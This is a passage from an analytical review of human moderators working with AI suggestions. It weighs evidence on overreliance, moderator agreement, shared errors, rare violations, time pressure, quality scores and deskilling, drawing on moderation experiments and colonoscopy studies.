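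Advice seemed to weaken the effect of threats, and interviews suggest why. One participant said the model's reasons pointed out the threatening language and reminded them to stay impartial. Others trusted the advice too much. One found links more credible "given the verification by AI", although nobody had verified the links and they led nowhere.

The study doesn't show whether advice made people more accurate, because the published tests measure which side they favoured, not how often they reached the crowd's verdict. It also had no group that saw the same suggestions attributed to other people, so it doesn't show how much the AI label mattered.

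### Whether a post has one right answer

Suppose a suggestion does bring moderators closer together. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the posts have right answers.

People who write and enforce policies often assume that more agreement means better decisions. *CoPE* (2025), the paper on the small model from Willner's company, explains that platforms largely do not let frontline reviewers use discretion, and that policy teams write very exacting standards to cover as many edge cases as they can. On this view, when two moderators disagree about a post, at least one of them has misapplied the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images, takes the same approach. Its annotators must judge only what the image shows under the given policy, setting aside their own preferences and general ideas of what is safe. The benchmark is hard even for people, because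 a small clause can change the correct answer.

This justifies measuring moderators against the policy, but not against one another. If the policy permits the comment in which the woman repeated a slur shouted at her, ten moderators who all remove it agree perfectly and are wrong.

A moderator's score can also depend on who decides what the policy says about each post, as it did at Snapchat. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers separately labelled posts from the social network Bluesky using Bluesky's own categories of harm, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely (kappa 0.813), but the researchers still judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe.

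Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with individual human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. Switching to the majority vote raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, although the texts, the instructions and the models' answers were the same.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that annotators in content moderation often disagree legitimately, so many posts have no single right answer. The paper scores models against a single label on test questions where people agreed. Where people disagreed, it scores models on how closely their predictions match the spread of human answers.

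On this second view, disagreement among moderators gives the platform useful information. If six of ten moderators would remove a post and four would keep it, the rule is probably unclear, and the platform could rewrite it or send the post to a specialist. If all ten see a suggestion to remove the post and follow it, the policy team sees a unanimous decision and has no reason to look at the rule. The platform also loses a warning that the model may be wrong, since in the Korean experiment the model was least reliable on comments that had divided people.

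#### How much disagreement the written rules explain

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit employees O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried to measure how often a disagreement is an error. They took more than 193,000 moderation decisions that a model had made offline and gave each one to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, along with the post and the rules of Reddit and the relevant community. This auditor assessed whether the decision followed from the rules, not what should happen to the post, and had to cite the rule before giving its answer. It placed each decision in one of three classes.

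- A rule directly supports the decision.
- The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- No rule supports it.

A decision in either of the first two classes counts as defensible. When the model approved a post that human moderators had removed, the auditor found the approval defensible about 80% of the time. Scoring the model against the moderators' decisions counts all these approvals as mistakes.

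That figure is probably too generous to the model. As O'Herlihy and Català note, removing a post requires a rule that forbids it, while approving one requires only that no such rule exists. All the decisions behind the 80% were approvals, so they had the easier test to pass. The auditor might also favour the decisions of another language model. Contrary to the paper's first argument, this preference would lead it to rate the model's decisions as more defensible, not less. As a better check, 121 people rated 30 of the cases, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the auditor's (0.66). Thirty cases are too few to show how this correlation varies between kinds of rule.

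Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to the dispute. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum, under three versions of the same rules. With only the rules' titles, it found that the opposite decision could also be justified in 18.2% of cases. The share fell to 8.8% with short descriptions added, and to 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. For removals alone, it fell from 32.0% to 10.2%.

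This evidence partly supports both sides. More than half of the apparent ambiguity disappeared once the auditor had the full rules, so those cases had an answer, and pointing moderators to the right clause would have helped those who disagreed. The remaining 7.4% stayed open even under rules that volunteers had refined for more than a decade, and on posts like those a suggestion can only make moderators agree. Most communities have less detailed rules than r/AskReddit, so the share that stays open is probably larger elsewhere.

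### Errors that every reviewer shares

In about 6% of the Reddit cases, the model and the human moderators made the same decision, but the auditor thought no rule supported it. Scoring by agreement counts these decisions as correct. There is no sign that the model influenced the moderators, since it made its decisions offline. Such cases could become more common when a model advises moderators.

Shared mistakes are harder to correct than independent ones. If ten unaided moderators each had a 30% chance of misjudging a post, independently of one another, more than half of them would be wrong about 5% of the time. If a model misjudged the same post, and all ten saw its verdict and each followed it 80% of the time, more than half would be wrong about 97% of the time.

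An appeal is like the same vote with fewer moderators. In the first of the two earlier scenarios for the invented queue, unaided moderators misjudge 150 of the 1,000 posts. Moderators with suggestions misjudge only 107, but the model also got 80 of those wrong. Suppose, generously, that users appeal every wrong decision and a second moderator reviews each one.

| First moderator | Second moderator | Wrong after the first decision | Wrong after the appeal |
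|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Unaided | 150 | 25 |
| Sees the suggestion | Sees the suggestion | 107 | 65 |
| Sees the suggestion | Unaided | 107 | 28 |

The suggestions help at the first decision, but if the second moderator sees them too, 40 more errors remain after the appeal than if no moderator had seen a suggestion. Hiding the suggestion from the second moderator prevents most of these extra errors. Hiding it would not help under the second possibility, in which unaided moderators would have misjudged the same 80 posts.

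Ratings on a scale show the same effect. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) draws on a theorem about averaging people's estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the group's average. Suppose a post deserves a severity score of 5, and two moderators give it 3 and 7. Each is off by 2, so their average squared error is 4. The diversity is also 4, and the average of their scores is 5, which is correct. Now suppose both first see a model's score of 7, and they answer 6 and 7. Their average squared error falls to 2.5, but the diversity falls to 0.25, and the average of their scores is now 6.5, which is 1.5 too high.

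The theorem also shows that shared advice makes a group's average judgment more accurate when the advice reduces individual errors by more than it reduces diversity. A very accurate model could do this on most posts, which would improve a platform's overall accuracy. On the posts that the model gets wrong, the moderators would still all err in the same direction.

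## Whether experimental results hold for professionals at work

How often a group of moderators would follow a model into the same mistake depends on how they behave at work, but most of the experiments recruited crowd workers for short tasks. Platforms also prepare their moderators in ways that the participants in these studies were not prepared. In a report on content moderation, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes how services write detailed guidelines for applying their policies and train the people who use them.

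### How the experiments differ from the job

| | In the experiments | On the job |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Mostly crowd workers, graduate students or ordinary users | Trained staff, in-house or outsourced |
| How many posts | From one tweet per person (Wang) to 2,400 posts (Snapchat) | Hundreds a day, for months or years |
| Wrong suggestions | Often planted by researchers, in up to half the trials | Whatever errors the model makes |
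| Consequences | A small bonus or none | A user loses a post, a threat stays up, or the moderator's own record suffers |
| Share of posts that break a rule | 90% at Snapchat | About 10% in Google's live queue |

Even the Snapchat experiment, by far the longest of these for each participant, gave each moderator only about twelve hours of decisions.

These differences bias the results in different directions, so no fixed adjustment can correct for them. Crowd workers who don't know the rules may follow bad advice more often than trained staff would, because they have little to check it against. They may also take less care because little is at stake. But people who get a wrong suggestion in every second trial have a reason to stay alert, and people who see only a few suggestions don't have time to get used to a reliable model. Both would make overreliance look smaller than it is on the job.

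Training may also change people's threshold for judging a comment toxic. Aviv Barnoy compared how a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its registered users judged the same real comments. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content*, the three applied different thresholds. If users and professionals start from different thresholds, the same AI suggestion could change one group's verdict but not the other's.

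### When violations are rare

The rarity of violations affects how often a model's advice is wrong, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that 100 posts in a queue of 1,000 break a rule, and that the model flags 90% of violating posts (its recall) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). It then flags 90 violating posts and, by mistake, 90 harmless ones. It clears the other 820, of which 10 are violating.

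In this queue, half of the model's flags are correct, as are 810 of its 820 "no violation" verdicts, or almost 99%. At 18 seconds a post, a moderator needs about four hours to read the cleared posts. She would meet a violation the model missed roughly every 25 minutes, with no way of telling in advance which post it will be. Careful reading nearly always leads her to agree with the model, so skimming the cleared posts seems sensible, even though they include the ten missed violations.

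The same model looks very different in queues with other mixes.

| Violating posts in 1,000 | Posts flagged | Flags that are right | Posts cleared | Violations among the cleared posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 892 | 1 in 892 |
| 100 | 180 | 50% | 820 | 1 in 82 |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 500 | 1 in 10 |
| 900 | 820 | 99% | 180 | 1 in 2 |

The model is 90% accurate in every row. Thomas and colleagues ran their offline tests on sets in which half the comments broke a rule, as in the third row. Their live pilot used the queue's natural mix, which was closer to the second row. A moderator who practised with the model on a balanced set would learn that its flags and clearances are each right nine times in ten. In the live queue, she would need to trust its flags much less and its clearances more.

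The aviation and medical research described earlier gives some reason to expect this kind of inattention. Psychologists have also found that people miss a larger share of targets in visual search tasks, such as simulated baggage screening, when targets are rare. Participants in those experiments looked for objects in pictures, usually without advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reading posts.

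Assisted moderators could miss these ten posts and still catch more violations overall than unaided ones. Suppose unaided moderators would catch 85 of the 100 violations, including 7 of the 10 that the model misses, and that with advice they catch only 1 of those 10. If they uphold 97% of the model's correct flags, they catch about 87 more, or 88 in total, slightly more than they would alone. But half the flags in this queue are false alarms. If seeing so many leads moderators to uphold only 90% of the correct flags, they catch 81 plus 1, and the advice lowers recall from 85% to 82%.

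In a queue of 1,000 posts, the advice would cause moderators to miss six violations among the cleared posts that they would otherwise have caught. These misses would lower recall by six percentage points but overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Google's pilot is the closest to a test in such a queue, and recall rose. However, the tool only highlighted keywords and never gave a "no violation" verdict, and the team used a deliberately broad version of the policies, which should have left few violations unflagged.

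Researchers need around 100 of the model's misses to estimate, within about ten percentage points, what share moderators catch. Misses are rare in the invented queue, so finding that many means reviewing 10,000 posts, or 50 hours of work. Twenty-five moderators could each do two hours, but that may be too short for them to grow complacent. Planting errors requires fewer posts but may make moderators unusually careful. A platform could avoid most of this problem by slipping a few known violations, each with a "no violation" verdict attached, into the ordinary queue each week.

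*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes human moderators today as mostly reviewing edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, labelling training data. In such queues, violations may be common and the model less accurate on them. The greater danger there would be following a wrong flag, the mistake the experiments have mainly studied.

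### Fourteen factors

Rarity is one of many conditions that could determine whether human review makes a difference. Mahlow's review, published in September 2026, identifies 14 factors that influence meaningful human involvement in partly automated moderation decisions. It is an integrative review, which can combine different kinds of research, and it builds on earlier conceptual work. Mahlow proposes using the factors to evaluate platforms' existing or planned arrangements. He adds that researchers do not yet understand well enough what determines the quality of partly automated decisions.

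Mahlow also works on HIIG's *Human in the Loop?*, a research project whose case studies include consumer lending, aviation and moderation. Wolfgang Schulz, the institute's research director, says that whether a person makes a difference depends on many things, including qualifications, liability rules and the ability to influence the machine's processes. In lending, the researchers ask whether staff can review an automated decision in full, can only change it, or must review it against fixed criteria. Similarly, a moderator who can only accept or reject the label "hate speech" has less influence than one who can open the conversation, apply a different rule or send the post to a specialist.

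Evidence from one of these fields may not hold in another. A loan officer can ask an applicant for another document, and a pilot often soon learns whether a warning was real. A moderator usually has a few seconds to decide, cannot question the author, and may never learn that a decision was wrong.

The evidence from moderators is uneven across the factors that most affect accuracy. Researchers have tested highlights and tags on working moderators at Google and Snapchat. But most of what they know about inattention to a machine's rare errors comes from aviation, medicine and monitoring tasks, and the best measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy. The argument that time pressure and quality scores distort review is based on descriptions of the job and reasoning about incentives.

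ITAS's *AGORA-KI* project, funded by the German research ministry since June 2026, should provide more accounts from moderators. Its researchers are interviewing moderators, developers, officials and people affected by hate speech or wrongful removals. They want to learn how automated decisions come about and whom the people involved hold responsible. Interviews can reveal pressures that an experiment would leave out, but they cannot measure how many errors those pressures cause.

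### Seconds per post and quality scores

A moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post makes 1,600 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Eadon, who worked on an interview study of the in-house moderation team at a mid-size platform, says the job requires discretion, discernment and memory of changing policies hundreds or even thousands of times a day. Outsourced moderators often work under harsher conditions, typically with low wages, only seconds to decide and demanding performance targets. HIIG describes moderators in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines reviewing highly disturbing material in precarious jobs.

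A time target can determine which suggestions a moderator checks. Suppose that accepting the model's verdict after a quick look takes 15 seconds, checking it properly takes 45, and the platform expects an average of 18. She can check only one post in ten properly. In the queue with rare violations, that is 100 posts out of 1,000, and the model has flagged 180. Even if she properly checks only flagged posts, she cannot get through them all, and she has no time to properly check any of the 820 that the model cleared.

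Experiments have put people under much less time pressure than moderators face at work. Schroeder and colleagues recommended 20 to 30 minutes for their labelling task, and annotators took 35 on average. Those annotators still adopted most of GPT-4's labels, so moderators with a quota might adopt more. Snapchat's moderators did not adopt the false tags even though they knew that the platform was recording their times, but they had no reason to think that a slow answer would have consequences outside the experiment. Neither the Snapchat study nor Google's pilot varied the time allowed per post.

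Quality scores create a different pressure, because a moderator who often disagrees with the auditor will look inaccurate. Suppose a woman posts a comment repeating a slur that was shouted at her, and the model wrongly labels it as hate speech. If the auditor also sees the model's label, and auditors fix only 20% of the model's errors, keeping the comment has a 20% chance of being scored as correct, while removing it has an 80% chance. The moderator would therefore protect their score by removing the comment, even if they were sure that the policy allows it.

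This would change if the auditor judged the post without seeing the label. If unaided auditors are right on 70% of the posts that the model gets wrong, as in an earlier invented example, keeping the comment up becomes the better choice for both the moderator's score and the woman.

Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times for possibly breaking its rules on violence and incitement. Two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Policy and subject experts decided that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board upheld their decision. A score based on agreement with the automated flags would have penalised the reviewer who correctly found no violation. The published account gives no sign that Meta scored reviewers this way, and no public experiment appears to have tested how such a score affects moderators' use of suggestions.

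Fatigue and distress might also make moderators more willing to accept the model's verdict, since overruling it takes effort. A long trial could test this by recording moderators' mental health alongside their accuracy and checking whether those in worse mental health catch fewer of the model's errors. Researchers could use an existing measure for this. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) covers 12 clinical and research measures and the countries and languages in which other researchers have validated them.

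### Loss of skill

Moderators who rely on suggestions for months may also get worse at judging posts by themselves. This would matter even if the model were always available, because moderators need the same skill to catch its errors. In the formula for team accuracy, this loss would lower *b*, the share of the model's errors that moderators correct.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help detect polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous. They counted only examinations done without AI, in the three months before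 the software arrived and the three months after.

| | Before AI came into use | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The share of examinations in which the doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

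This was a retrospective observational study, so the researchers compared existing records and did not assign anyone to use the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists other possible explanations, including trends over time, seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients. The mix could easily change if doctors used the software on some patients and not others. The detection rate also can't show whether a doctor missed an adenoma or the patient had none. The reviewers searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

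A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure related to the Polish one but not the same.

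| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but had no significant effect on the experienced ones. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' rate seems to have stayed higher, at 36.3% compared with 31.9% at the start, but this rise almost vanished in a model that accounted for differences between individual doctors (odds ratio 1.03). That is probably because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few of the last examinations.

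The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.8 falls inside both studies' intervals, and for the Norwegian doctors it would mean a drop from about 28% to 24%. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. It was more carefully designed, since it followed the same doctors through planned phases. But the phases always came in the same order, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last one.

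Neither result transfers easily to moderators. An endoscopist searches a moving image for a shape that changes little from year to year, while a moderator reads words and applies rules that change. A moderator who stops reading policies closely because the model cites the right clause might fall behind faster than an endoscopist would. But a model that explains unfamiliar slang could teach moderators something they retain. The polyp software only marks a place to look, which is more like highlighting words than giving a verdict with reasons, and a verdict may leave people less to practise.

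Neumann and colleagues expect communities that moderate themselves to lose expertise if a model applies their rules for them. Volunteers in these communities write, discuss and apply the rules, and by applying them they learn how the rules should change. If a model takes over that step, they lose knowledge they need to revise the rules. Neumann and colleagues give no measurements, and their argument concerns models that replace moderators' judgment. They recommend that models only assist or supplement human decisions, which suggests that they think this risk is smaller when people still decide.

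A platform could measure how a model's suggestions affect its moderators' unaided accuracy by hiding the suggestions on a random share of posts throughout the year. If moderators became less accurate on those posts during that time, but a comparable group working without suggestions did not, the suggestions would be the likely cause.

### Whether professionals resist bad advice

Defenders of assisted review can reasonably argue that trained moderators may reject bad advice that a crowd worker would accept, because they know the rules, see the same kinds of post every day and have a job to protect. The main evidence is the Snapchat experiment, in which 25 professionals were no less accurate on posts with false tags, whereas Wang and colleagues' crowd workers moved toward GPT-3's wrong explanations.

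Besides having different participants, the two studies used different posts and scoring. Snapchat's moderators saw marked words, while Wang's raters read persuasive paragraphs. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give moderators and crowd workers the same suggestions on the same posts.

Professionals may also resist advice whether it is good or bad. Snapchat's moderators did not become more accurate with correct tags either. In four of the clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves over a stronger system. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it. A moderator who resists advice is less likely to be misled by a poor model but misses much of the benefit of a good one.

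Training doesn't reliably protect people either. The 2012 review of clinical software found that wrong advice led to errors, even though users of such software are usually trained clinicians, and the Polish doctors whose detection rate fell were all experienced. Moderators also vary a great deal, as the unaided scores at Snapchat showed, and an in-house specialist is very different from a new recruit with a quota at an outsourcing firm.

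The only direct evidence on working moderators is one randomised experiment and one uncontrolled pilot, run at different companies. The experiment covered only hate speech and used simulated tags, and the pilot's participants were volunteers. Neither study showed moderators an explicit "no violation" verdict, which is the advice they would see most often in a queue like Google's.
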